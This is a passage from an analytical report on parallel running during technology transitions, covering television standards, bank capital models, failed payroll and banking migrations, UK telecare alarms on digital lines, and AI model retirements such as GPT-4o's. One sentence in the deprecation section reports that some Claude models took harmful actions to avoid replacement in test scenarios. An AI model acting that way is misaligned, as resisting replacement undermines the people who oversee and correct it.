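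People may also buy converters too late. *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1995) models a converter that connects old and new users whichever group buys it, so each group would like the other to pay. Suppose a converter costs $100 and the interest rate is 5%, so an old user saves $5 by waiting a year. Few people use the new system at first, but the yearly benefit of connecting with them rises by $1 each year. The old user buys after five years, when that benefit reaches $5. But people on the new system benefit as much from the converter as its owner does, so the combined benefit reaches $5 after two and a half years. In Choi's model, old users who buy converters always wait exactly twice as long as would be best for everyone.

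This exact result depends on simple assumptions, including steady growth of the new system, and applies only to two-way converters. Choi notes that a one-way converter helps only its owner, who therefore has no reason to buy at the wrong time. A television converter box is one-way, but it also benefits others, because each household that gets one makes it easier to close the old signal and reuse the spectrum. That is a fair argument for subsidising the boxes, as Congress did in 2009.

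*Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters* (Sen, Jin and colleagues, 2009) describes a model in which users repeatedly choose between an old network and a better new one, based on quality, price and the number of people they can reach. A converter helps the new network because its first users can reach everybody on the old one, but it also helps the old network because those who stay can still reach the people who have left. It can rescue a technology that would otherwise have disappeared, and improving the converter can lower the market share of one network or even both. A converter can also cause users to keep switching back and forth so that the market never settles, which doesn't happen in the model without converters.

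*Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, a study of digital goods, reports a more favourable result. In its model, the old and new firms agree to supply cheap converters unless network effects are very large, because converters soften price competition. Their agreement sometimes makes society as a whole better off.

For television, the length of the parallel period seems to depend a lot on which way the converter works. A box that lets an old set receive the new signal removes a reason to keep the old signal on. A new set that can also receive the old signal makes it safer for viewers to buy early, but lets stations put off moving without losing those viewers. Viewers may not want to pay for a box, though. Farrell and Shapiro recall that owners of existing sets resisted buying converters after the United States adopted an incompatible colour standard in 1950.

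### ATSC 3.0, a transition with no end date

American television is now going through another transition, from ATSC 1.0, the standard that replaced analog, to ATSC 3.0. The new standard offers sharper pictures, better sound, emergency alerts aimed at particular areas, and a way to send data to devices other than televisions, but most existing sets can't receive it. In 2017 the FCC allowed stations to start using it voluntarily, but required nearly all that did to keep broadcasting at least their main channel in ATSC 1.0. The FCC's *Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) reviews the transition so far.

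This time the government had no second channel to lend, and a station can't send both signals on one channel, so stations in the same area share channels. One station, known as a lighthouse, converts its transmitter to ATSC 3.0 and carries the new signals of several others. In return, a partner that still broadcasts in 1.0 carries the lighthouse's 1.0 signal. Each station gets only part of the lighthouse's capacity, too little to show most of what the new standard can do. Sharing therefore helps to prolong the parallel period, because viewers see little reason to buy a new set and stations have little reason to stop serving the old ones.

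As in the analog transition, stations have separate duties to keep the old signal on air and to copy the programmes. The simulcast duty, which here means offering the main channel in 1.0, has no expiry date. A separate rule requires the programmes on the two versions to be "substantially similar". The FCC set that rule to expire in July 2023, then extended it to July 17, 2027. If nothing else changes, stations will still have to broadcast in 1.0 after that date, but they could put their best programmes on 3.0 alone.

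By October 2025, full-power stations had launched ATSC 3.0 in more than 80 markets, which contain over 70% of the population. But only seven of those launches had happened since January 2024. By the end of 2024, companies had sold about 14 million televisions that could receive ATSC 3.0, but only 300,000 separate converters. The FCC knew of no cable or satellite company that carried the new signals.

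In February 2025, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) asked the FCC to set dates for ending ATSC 1.0 broadcasts. Full-power stations in the 55 largest markets, which cover about 70% of viewers, would have to stop in February 2028, and those elsewhere in February 2030. The NAB also wanted the FCC to require ATSC 3.0 tuners in all new sets. It argued that individual broadcasters could not coordinate the rest of the transition on their own. In the game above, the NAB was asking the government to bind both players. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents device makers, opposed the tuner requirement because it saw too little evidence yet that consumers wanted the new service.

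In October 2025, by contrast, the FCC proposed ending the simulcast duty and the similarity rule but setting no date for stations to leave 1.0, so each could decide when to do so. It argued that stations would not abandon viewers, because advertising supplies more than half their revenue. It also asked for views on ending the duty only once enough people in a market had suitable equipment, which would be similar to the 85% test that failed to end analog television.

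The American Television Alliance, a coalition that includes pay-television companies, doubted that stations' incentives were so reliable. ATSC 3.0 lets a station sell data services, and if those earned enough, a station might drop 1.0 even though few viewers could receive the new signal. Gray, a large station owner, replied that data income would support television rather than replace it. Gray cited an estimate that data services could supply about 20% of station revenue by 2029. If that is right, most stations would still need their audience, though a struggling station with few viewers might be tempted to drop 1.0.

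For now, the simulcast duty probably isn't what keeps stations on 1.0. The FCC said that no full-power station had ever asked for a waiver from it. Stations also kept their secondary channels available in 1.0, although no rule required it, and broadcasters said they were unlikely to stop simulcasting until most viewers could receive 3.0. Some stations may have assumed that a waiver request would fail. But if most would keep simulcasting anyway, the FCC's proposal to end the duty would free few of them, and all would still have to wait for the set makers. Ending the similarity rule could help a little more, since stations could then offer programming on 3.0 that gives people a reason to buy a new set. The FCC found no evidence in 2023 that this rule was getting in the way, but two years later it found broadcasters' complaints about the rule compelling.

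Low-power stations, which serve small areas, object to any deadline that would include them. Existing rules already let them switch to ATSC 3.0 without simulcasting, and the NAB's petition would also have left them out. But Sinclair, another large station owner, has since pushed for a coordinated national shutdown of 1.0 that would include them. *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown* (Butts, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 the low-power stations' trade association told the FCC it would support the NAB on a mandate for full-power stations but strongly opposed one for its own members. Many low-power stations may not want ATSC 3.0. *LPTV Advocates Petition FCC for Voluntary 5G Broadcasts* (Butts, 2026) reports that in August their advocates petitioned the FCC to allow voluntary broadcasts in a 5G format instead.

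*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) analyses a game in which two players both gain from using the same technology but disagree about which one. If the disagreement is mild, almost any way of choosing works. If each side has a lot to gain from its own favourite, both fight for it, and customers may put off buying until they know who has won.

Edward Czarnecki, a board member of the group that develops the ATSC standards, sent the FCC a game-theoretic analysis in September 2026. He compared a transition with no required date, one with an early target and one with a later target. He concluded that having no date was "the policy structure least able to address the coordination problem" (Winslow, 2026, *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies*). Czarnecki filed as an individual, but he also works for a company in the emergency-alert business,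 so he is hardly neutral. His conclusion follows if ATSC 3.0 is worth having, which he states as a condition. Low-power stations that prefer 5G dispute that condition, and game theory can't resolve the disagreement.

The FCC has still not decided which option to pursue. On December 2, 2026, its chairman, Brendan Carr, said it was not "all in" on any option, including ATSC 3.0, 5G broadcasting, an auction of broadcast spectrum and doing nothing. Tayloe and Daneman (2026) report in *Carr* that he expects the question of broadcasters' spectrum to come before the FCC in 2027. At the same event, a Gray executive asked for a "hard sunset date" because it is difficult to get device makers to commit without one. Butts had already judged in November that the NAB's proposed dates were very unlikely to hold. Given all this, a TV maker would probably put the chance of a firm date well below 60%.

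### Who gains from delay in AI?

A company seems much more likely to want a parallel period to end when the old system takes up capacity it could use for something else. In the 1990s, stations got a second channel at no charge and had little reason to return it quickly. With ATSC 3.0, they have to fit both signals into the channels they already have, and their trade association is now asking for a deadline to end the parallel period. An AI developer also has to pay to run the old model on hardware that could serve the new one, and it usually wants to retire the old one.

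Customers have the opposite incentive. To migrate, they must rewrite prompts and repeat tests, and if the old model still works, they may gain little by doing this today instead of next month. But they aren't usually waiting for each other. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes gains nothing when another hospital changes models. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish such individual switching costs from network effects, where people's choices depend on what others do. The coordination game therefore explains much less of the delay in AI than in television. It still applies in some cases. For example, a bank may wait for its software supplier to approve a new model while the supplier waits for enough banks to ask.

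A developer can end a parallel period much more easily than the FCC could, because it controls both models and can announce an end date. If a parallel period in AI runs longer than planned, the most likely cause is that the developer gave in to customers it did not want to lose.

There is some evidence that customers migrate late. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days, after complaints. Google still serves Gemini 2.5 to existing customers with no end date, even though it evidently wants the hardware back. Microsoft's automatic upgrades would have little purpose if everyone moved in time. These are only hints, and it is hard to say how common late migration is. Developers publish retirement dates, but not usually how many customers are still on a model in its last week, and a developer that postpones a date can overwrite the old one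 on its web page.

A mandate would probably make customers migrate later, if only because they could skip versions. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months. If it shuts down each model when the next one arrives, customers have to migrate every six months. If the law requires it to keep each model for a year after its successor arrives, customers can stay on one model for 18 months and then move straight to the newest, skipping the two in between. They would migrate only a third as often, so there would be fewer chances for regressions. However, each change would be bigger, and customers would spend longer on a model that may have known faults.

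Television viewers also prepared more slowly after Congress postponed the 2009 switch-off, though the extra months still helped. Because the extension came late, it may have taught people to doubt the next deadline too. A minimum period announced at the start should cause less of that doubt. A rule that kept the old model running until most customers had left would be riskier, because customers could extend the period just by not switching.

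The opposite worry is that a developer could use a mandate to slow down its rivals. Farrell and Simcoe note that firms may try to delay a new standard when competitors are ahead in implementing it, and they cite a study of such efforts during Wi-Fi's development. A large AI developer with spare hardware might support a long compulsory period because a smaller competitor could not afford it. The large developer could also benefit because customers who have to migrate anyway have a good reason to try other companies' models, and the mandate would delay that. Farrell and Saloner found in their work on converters that the only supplier of a technology may want to make conversion costly. Similarly, a developer could keep its old model available while making it hard to move prompts and tools to another company's model.

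How serious this is depends on what the rule requires. Requiring developers to keep an old model available wouldn't stop a rival from releasing a better one, and a newcomer would have no old model to keep running. The burden would fall mainly on small developers that already have customers and want to use all their hardware for a new model. Requiring months of shadow running before launch would help an established company more, because it would delay a rival's new model while the established company's model was already on sale.

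## What happened in other fields that ran old and new systems together, or did not?

Large American banks had to run a new method of measuring risk alongside the old one for at least a year before they could rely on it. Two government payrolls and a British bank switched to new systems that failed badly enough to bring official inquiries. British phone companies have run copper and digital networks side by side for years, but some frail people still lost their emergency alarms because each home switched from copper to digital all at once.

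### Banks that calculated everything twice

A bank's capital is roughly the money that its owners lose before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum for it as a share of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than government bonds. Under the standard method, regulators choose the weights. Under the "advanced approaches", which took effect in the United States in 2008, a large bank estimates the risks with its own models. This gives the bank a reason to prefer models that produce low estimates, because they reduce the capital it must have.

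The regulators therefore required a trial. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014), the framework generally covered banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Each had to complete a "parallel run" of at least four consecutive calendar quarters. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, the bank's board first had to approve a written plan and budget, which a national bank had to send to its regulator at least 60 days before the run began. This was a shadow run, because the bank could not use its own models to set its capital until the run ended.

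To end its parallel run, a bank had to complete at least one year and show its regulator that its systems for measuring and managing risk had met the framework's standards throughout. Banks that the rule covered from the start had to adopt their plans by October 2008. The regulators let eight banking groups out in February 2014, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. Bank of America followed in September 2015, according to A&O Shearman's *US Banking Agencies Approve Bank of America to Begin Using Advanced Approaches* (2015). More than five years passed between the deadline for the first plans and the 2014 approvals. Some of that time may have been spent on preparation, since the regulators' announcement doesn't give the dates when the runs started.

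These banks had to keep using the old calculation after the run ended. Rules that the regulators completed in July 2013 required them to meet the minimum capital ratios under both their own models and the standard method that applied to banks generally. A bank's models could therefore make its capital requirement stricter than the standard one, but not looser. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and the minimum ratio is 8%. Its models put its risk-weighted assets at $100 billion, which gives a ratio of 10%. The standard method puts them at $140 billion, which gives 7.1%, so the bank has to raise capital or cut risk.

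This floor works like the simple controller in the pendulum experiment described earlier, which limits what the neural network may do. It also helps explain why banks stayed in the parallel run so long. Under the 2013 rules, a bank that finished the run had to pass a second test and still had to pass the first in full, so it had little reason to hurry.

The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC (2015), the three federal agencies that supervise banks, clarified parts of their own rule because of what they had observed while reviewing the parallel runs. It is much harder to tell whether the runs also prevented any losses, because every bank of that size had to do one and there are no similar banks to compare them with. The exit test also mainly checked whether a bank's systems met the standards. A year of ordinary business is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a financial crisis, and the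 standard method is not a reliable guide to that either.

### Two payrolls

Payroll is especially well suited to parallel running. The old and new systems can both calculate the same person's pay for the same fortnight, and the payroll office can compare the results to the cent. Any difference needs an explanation, and the office can usually check the contract or the law to see which figure is right.

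Queensland Health, which runs public hospitals in the Australian state of Queensland, switched to a new payroll system in March 2010. Bright Law's *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report* quotes the official inquiry's conclusion that the launch was about two and a half years late. In the first figures given to parliament, in April 2010, state minister Paul Lucas (2010) said that about 18,000 people had some problem with the first pay run and that 1,800 of them received little or no pay. The 18,000 were almost a quarter of the department's 78,000 staff. The amount affected was $14.5 million, or about 7% of that pay run.

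The inquiry put the failure in "the front rank of failures in public administration in this country" and estimated that the system would cost about A$1.2 billion over the following eight years. *Evidence of Testing* (Ross, 2013) reports both the inquiry's judgment and its estimate. Ross's firm sells software testing and gave evidence to the inquiry.

A parallel run might have saved the launch, depending on what it included. Lucas blamed business practices that had not allowed for a change in how staff entered data. Suppose a nurse swaps a Tuesday shift for a Saturday night. If testers give both systems the same finished record of that swap, they can check whether the new system pays the right rate, but not whether the payroll office can enter thousands of such swaps before payday. To learn that, the office would have had to do its real work in both systems for at least one pay cycle, at roughly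 double the effort.

If Lucas was right about the cause, a full parallel run with the real staff would probably have revealed the problem, but comparing calculations alone probably would not have. An old system that still worked could also have paid the 1,800 in the meantime. But Lucas was speaking only weeks after the launch and said he did not want to prejudge an independent review. As a minister, he also had some reason to attribute the problem to office routines rather than to the decision to launch.

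In 2009, Canada's federal government set out to replace its 40-year-old pay system with a new one, Phoenix. The old system paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, planned a pilot with one department. A House of Commons committee quotes the auditors' explanation that the pilot would have tested Phoenix in a real setting without affecting pay, because the old system would still have been processing it. The pilot would have been a shadow run covering only one of the 101 departments and agencies.

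Phoenix executives cancelled the pilot in June 2015, and the system went live in 2016. They had found major defects in critical functions, according to a summary of the audit published by NIK, Poland's state audit office. The pay advisers who were going to use Phoenix never completed their final tests, and nobody tested the whole system before launch. The department had also removed or postponed some functions, including retroactive pay, which a payroll needs when a pay rise applies to earlier months. Of the 81 remaining functions that the auditors reviewed, 20% (about 16) had failed their tests, and the department did not retest them. The missing functions led to more pay errors and a longer queue of unresolved pay requests.

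The executives cancelled the pilot because they already knew about serious problems, though it might have revealed more. The Auditor General told parliament that the department had removed functions, cut back testing and given up the pilot to stay within its budget and timetable (openparliament.ca). A legal duty to complete the pilot could have changed the result if it had also made the launch depend on passing. Otherwise, the department could have run the pilot, recorded the failures and launched anyway.

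Pay could also have looked fine in one department while going wrong in others. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the project had not fully consulted other departments about what they needed Phoenix to do. Going back would have been hard because the government was also moving pay work for nearly half of the departments into a central service. A working copy of the old software would have been of limited use to a department that no longer had its own pay office.

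### TSB's weekend migration

TSB, a British retail bank, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems, for which it paid several hundred million pounds a year. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB said the move would cut its costs by £160 million a year, Computer Weekly reports.

TSB moved some services early, including cash machines and card payments, but transferred most of its customer services and data over the weekend of April 20–22, 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, called the plan a "predominantly single migration event" to a newly built platform and said TSB was the first major British bank to attempt a migration of this scale and complexity.

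Afterwards, up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The law firm Slaughter and May investigated for TSB and concluded that neither the platform nor Sabis, the Sabadell subsidiary that built and ran it, had been ready. The failure cost TSB about £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses, roughly two years of the savings it had hoped for. Regulators later fined it £48 million, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

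A gradual migration would probably have limited the damage. If TSB had first moved 50,000 customers and then waited a month, any faults that appeared with that many users would have affected 50,000 people instead of nearly two million. But some faults may appear only when very large numbers of people log in at once, and a small first group would not have triggered those. TSB would also have had to run both platforms in the meantime and keep paying Lloyds.

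TSB could also have found at least some of the problems without parallel running, by testing both of its new data centres. Sabis tested only one and kept this from the board, according to a former board member's account of the findings in Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019). TSB accepted that wider tests might have exposed the faults before they affected customers.

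A shadow run might even have falsely reassured TSB. The bank could have copied every payment to the new platform and checked that the balances matched. But customers mainly complained that the website and app hardly worked, and nobody would have been logging in to the new ones during such a run. To find that fault, TSB would also have had to send realistic traffic to them.

### British phone lines and personal alarms

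In November 2017, BT, Britain's largest phone company, announced it would retire its copper telephone network by the end of 2025 and carry calls over internet connections instead. Other companies did the same. The government did not order the change, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New measures to better protect vulnerable customers agreed with Telecoms firms* (2023).

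Staying on the old copper network also had risks, including for people who needed to call for help, because the network was failing. Manufacturers no longer make some of its parts, and the engineers who understand it are retiring. It had over 2,600 major incidents in the year to March 2025, each affecting at least 500 customers, according to a ministerial answer republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). Ofcom, the communications regulator, later recorded a fall in reports of resilience incidents from 1,518 to 616 in a year, and attributed much of the fall to lines leaving the copper network.

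About 2 million people in Britain use telecare, usually a pendant or button that calls a monitoring centre if they fall. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025) explains how a digital phone line can stop these alarms working. Older alarms send their signals as sounds over the phone line, and a digital line may corrupt them. A copper line also carries enough electricity to run a simple phone in a power cut, while a digital line needs a router that runs on mains power. Ofcom requires phone companies to provide at least an hour of backup for customers who rely on a landline to call the emergency services. That duty does not cover telecare alarms, because they call a monitoring centre instead of 999.

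The department recorded serious incidents, "including a small number of fatalities", in which alarms had not worked properly after the switch. In some cases the phone company had not identified the customer as an alarm user, and in others the alarm connection had technical faults. The department gave no exact number of deaths. In December 2025 a minister said that the government had no figure for how many vulnerable customers the migration had affected (Narayan, 2025, *Voice over Internet Protocol*).

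The best-documented failures were at Virgin Media, a large cable company. Ofcom (2025) found that the company failed to identify and record alarm users properly between August 2022 and December 2023. It also disconnected known alarm users when they did not respond to its messages about the migration. This put thousands of people at direct risk, because their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre while the line was off. Ofcom fined the company £23.8 million, after a 30% discount for admitting the failings and settling. Virgin Media later contacted 42,991 alarm users to help them migrate, but neither it nor Ofcom has said exactly how many were affected, according to BBC News' *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'*.

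Virgin Media reported serious incidents to Ofcom in November and December 2023. The technology secretary met the phone companies on December 14, and by December 18 they had signed a charter. They agreed to stop forcing customers to switch unless they were fully confident those customers would be protected, and not to move any alarm user until the phone company, the customer or the alarm company had confirmed that a compatible alarm was working. BT then moved its deadline from December 2025 to January 31, 2027, according to Silicon UK's *BT Extends Deadline For PSTN Switch To Digital Landlines*. The Independent's *BT delays new digital network switchover timetable* reports that when BT resumed switching customers, it started with those who had broadband and never used their landline.

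Britain ran copper and digital phone lines in parallel for years, but a household typically had only one or the other. In American television, by contrast, a viewer with a converter box could compare the analog and digital signals before analog ended. Keeping a household's copper line on until someone had tested the household's alarm on the digital line would have prevented some of the harm, including the disconnections at Virgin Media. It would have helped less with alarm users whom nobody had identified, because nobody would have known to test their alarms. A test done while the power is on also doesn't show what happens in a power cut.

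A single successful test call would not prove much either. The consumer organisation Which? reports that, for older alarms on digital lines, the telecare industry's association puts the failure rate at 2.3% to 3.4% of calls and a consultancy puts it at 5%. Which? also cites rates of up to 11.5% in specific cases. If an alarm fails at random on 3% of calls, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 20 test calls is slightly less than even. In practice, the faults are probably concentrated in certain combinations of alarm, line and monitoring centre, which would make them easier to find in a laboratory.

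As Which? acknowledges, none of these estimates includes a failure rate for the same alarms on copper lines. Alarms did fail before the switch. When one telecare provider, Progress Lifeline, began using automated calls to ask its customers to test their alarms, about 60% responded, and 23% of those reported a problem with their equipment. The Department of Health and Social Care says this testing had no specific connection with the digital switch. If the phone companies had measured how often alarm calls failed on copper before moving anyone, they would now know how much worse digital lines are.

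About 1.09 million UK phone lines were still on the old analogue network at the end of October 2026, according to regional figures in *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines yet to make digital* (Jackson, 2026). There had been 1.5 million in July, so at the same pace around 700,000 would remain at the deadline. Openreach, the part of BT that runs most of the country's lines, says it will not move the date again. About 300,000 of the remaining lines are at business premises, and some are connected to lift telephones, fire alarms and payment terminals. Organisations may not know they have some of these lines.

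Households that miss the January 2027 deadline will move to a temporary emergency phone service, and Openreach will keep their broadband running where it can. *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Openreach will charge phone companies at least £35 a month for each of these lines, more than a modern digital service costs. Openreach describes the service as a safety net and not a reason to delay. The high price gives phone companies a reason to finish moving customers to digital lines without cutting off those who have not replied. Businesses will not get the same protection, according to Jackson's September report.

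Another interim service, which BT said it would launch in 2025, keeps the copper wire into the home, with its own power, after the old network closes. It should last until the end of 2030, but it does not work on lines that also carry broadband. Telecompaper's *BT says over 95% of customers have migrated to digital landlines* reports that BT has also tried pausing broadband for customers who ignore its letters, while leaving their phones on, to get their attention. This is much safer than what Virgin Media did, because an alarm on the phone line still works.

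The checks for customers' alarms are still not fully reliable. Telecompaper's *Ofcom secures telecare customer commitments from BT* reports that Ofcom secured changes from BT in September 2026, after finding that staff could make mistakes when asking customers about alarms before moving their lines.

### How much the failures can prove

Official inquiries investigate disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often a method works. Suppose 100 organisations replace their payroll systems. Eighty switch at once and 20 run both systems first, and 5% of each group fail badly. Four of the five resulting inquiries will then describe an organisation that skipped the parallel run, although skipping it made no difference. The banks are also a selected group, because the rule applied only to the very largest.

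The cases also differed in ways other than parallel running. The managers of Phoenix dropped the pilot under the same pressure that led them to remove functions and cut other tests. TSB moved most of its customers at once to a platform that Sabis had not fully tested. At Virgin Media, poor records of who had an alarm weakened every other safeguard. An organisation that skips a parallel run is probably more likely to skip other precautions, so the cases make parallel running look more protective than it is. Shadow trials of medical AI provide closer evidence, because researchers can compare a model's answers with what doctors decided for the same patients.

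Who decided that the new system was ready may have mattered as much as the parallel run itself. A bank needed its regulator's permission to rely on its models, and the regulator had no launch date to meet and didn't benefit from any savings. The executives in charge of Phoenix had a budget and a timetable to meet, and they could cancel the pilot themselves. An AI developer that had to run its old and new models together, but could judge the results itself, would be in much the same position as those executives.

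## What happens to AI users when an older model is withdrawn?

AI developers decide when to retire their models, and how much warning users get depends on the company and on whether they use the model through an app or an API. In 2026, some customers had six months to move to a newer model, while others learned of the change on the day their requests began going to the newer model.

### What the developers promise

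OpenAI's promise of six months' notice covers generally available models in its API. Specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat or coding, get at least three months. OpenAI warns that previews may get as little as two weeks, and advises businesses not to depend on them unless they can move quickly. Notice periods vary more in ChatGPT. In May 2026 OpenAI gave users 90 days' warning before withdrawing its o3 model, but only 30 days for GPT-4.5.

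Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired and lists no exception for safety. Users of Claude 2 got six months' notice in 2025, but every model given a retirement date since December 2025 has had between 60 and 62 days. Anthropic also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, so customers have a rough idea of how long it will be available.

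Google has been less predictable. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave the earliest date each model might close but no minimum notice. In February 2026 Google gave users of Gemini 2.0 Flash more than three months' warning. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released on August 13, lasted eight weeks. On October 8 Google announced that Gemini 3.8 Flash had replaced it and that requests for the old model were already going to the new one. An introductory price for 3.7 Flash had been due to run until the end of December.

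Customers still using Gemini 2.5 also had less time than they might have expected. In September Google said it would serve them "until further notice", and it gave that notice on November 2. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, shows that requests for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash started going to newer models on December 1, 29 days later. The smaller 2.5 Flash-Lite remains available. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October as its most capable model, and will redirect requests for it to newer models on December 15, two months later.

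A model can last longer on one service than on another. Google Cloud sells Gemini models to businesses, and in mid-November its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed 3.7 Flash among the models available for cheaper, delayed requests. Google Cloud had also postponed the retirement of the image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from October 2026 to March 2027.

| Service | Notice | After the end date | Extra access |
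|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | At least six months, less for variants, previews and safety problems | The model is unavailable | Dedicated capacity in some cases |
| ChatGPT | 15 days for GPT-4o, 30 for GPT-4.5, 90 for o3 | Chats continue on a newer model | Seven more weeks of GPT-4o in some business and education tools |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | Requests fail | Claude Opus 3, on request |
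| Google's developer API | From none to more than three months | Requests often go to a newer model | Existing users kept Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash for ten weeks after Google closed them to new ones |
| Google Cloud | Google sets a date once the next stable version is out | Requests typically fail | Google has postponed some dates |

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, including withdrawn ones, for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI's and Google's deprecation pages contain no similar promise. One unusual reason for Anthropic's policy is that some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement in fictional test scenarios, and the company thinks a gentler retirement might make that less likely.

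A developer that has stored a retired model can make it available again. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app and, on request, through the API. It chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers found it especially interesting. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit to doing the same for later models.

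Some developers also publish the weights of certain models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025 and Google with Gemma 4 in April 2026. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running that exact version, whatever the developer does next. This requires suitable hardware and someone to maintain it, so it is realistic for a university laboratory or a software company, but less so for someone who mostly uses a chatbot on their phone. It is not an option for models whose weights stay on the developer's servers, as GPT-4o's did.

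### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. Users got no warning period. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the older models disappeared from a consumer account as soon as it received GPT-5. Existing GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5.

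Many users objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who had relied on the model through anxiety and depression. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for paying users and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12 it was back in the menu by default for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. The cheapest plan it lists cost $20 a month, and free users did not get GPT-4o back.

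After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, people who valued it for sensitive or emotional conversations could select it but were no longer guaranteed to get it. In late September the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of such a conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users only 15 days' notice. OpenAI explained that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

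That figure is low partly because most people couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one ChatGPT user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the option. Even 0.1% is a lot of people, at 100,000 for every 100 million users. OpenAI's figure shows that only a small share of users still used GPT-4o by the end, but it doesn't measure how hard the rest had found it to leave.

Organisations got more time than individuals. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu accounts can also switch on older models for a limited transition, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. These customers may well have had more work to migrate, but individuals who had built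 small businesses around GPT-4o also had to migrate, and they had less time to do it.

OpenAI kept some dated versions of GPT-4o in its API, so a user with a little programming skill could keep talking to one. But on February 17 it removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the alias for the version used in ChatGPT. Wu found that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so it lacked the changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o in 2025.

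### Who objected, and why

Two studies collected posts on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers coded every post by hand. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user who ran a creative business called losing the model without warning "a huge blow to business", while others wrote about the model as a friend.

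Most posts received none of Lai's codes. Of the 611 that received at least one, about a third mentioned work and two thirds mentioned attachment. Lai also argues that taking away the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. That is plausible, but the evidence is only that the two kinds of language appeared in the same posts, which, as Lai acknowledges, doesn't show that one caused the other.

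Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into categories. About 23,000 posts gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could be counted under up to two reasons. Trust or an ongoing relationship appeared in 37% of these posts, the model's style or the quality of its answers in 31%, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. Only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together.

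Neither sample shows what ordinary users thought. People who moved to GPT-5 without much trouble had no reason to post under a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o, and those who did post wrote about ten posts each in Wu's sample. The studies are better evidence of what the objectors wanted than of how many there were. A large share of them wanted the company of a particular model.

It is less clear whether the newer models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) clinically compared several generations of GPT models to test that complaint, which it says nobody had done before, and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If that is right, some users were reacting to a change in manner or to the loss itself. The loss would be no less real to them, but OpenAI would find it harder to fix by improving the new model's empathy.

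### What the extra six months achieved

OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o partly because some subscribers needed more time to move work, such as developing creative ideas, to its replacement. The extra six months gave them that time and let OpenAI change the replacement. OpenAI credits these users' feedback with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered friendlier styles and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

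The extension did not end the protest. Posting under the hashtag rose again after the January announcement and peaked around the February retirement, above its August level. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives or how to switch. Wu takes this as a sign that users doubted whether any replacement could work. The share may also be low because people looking for help with another model would probably not ask under this hashtag.

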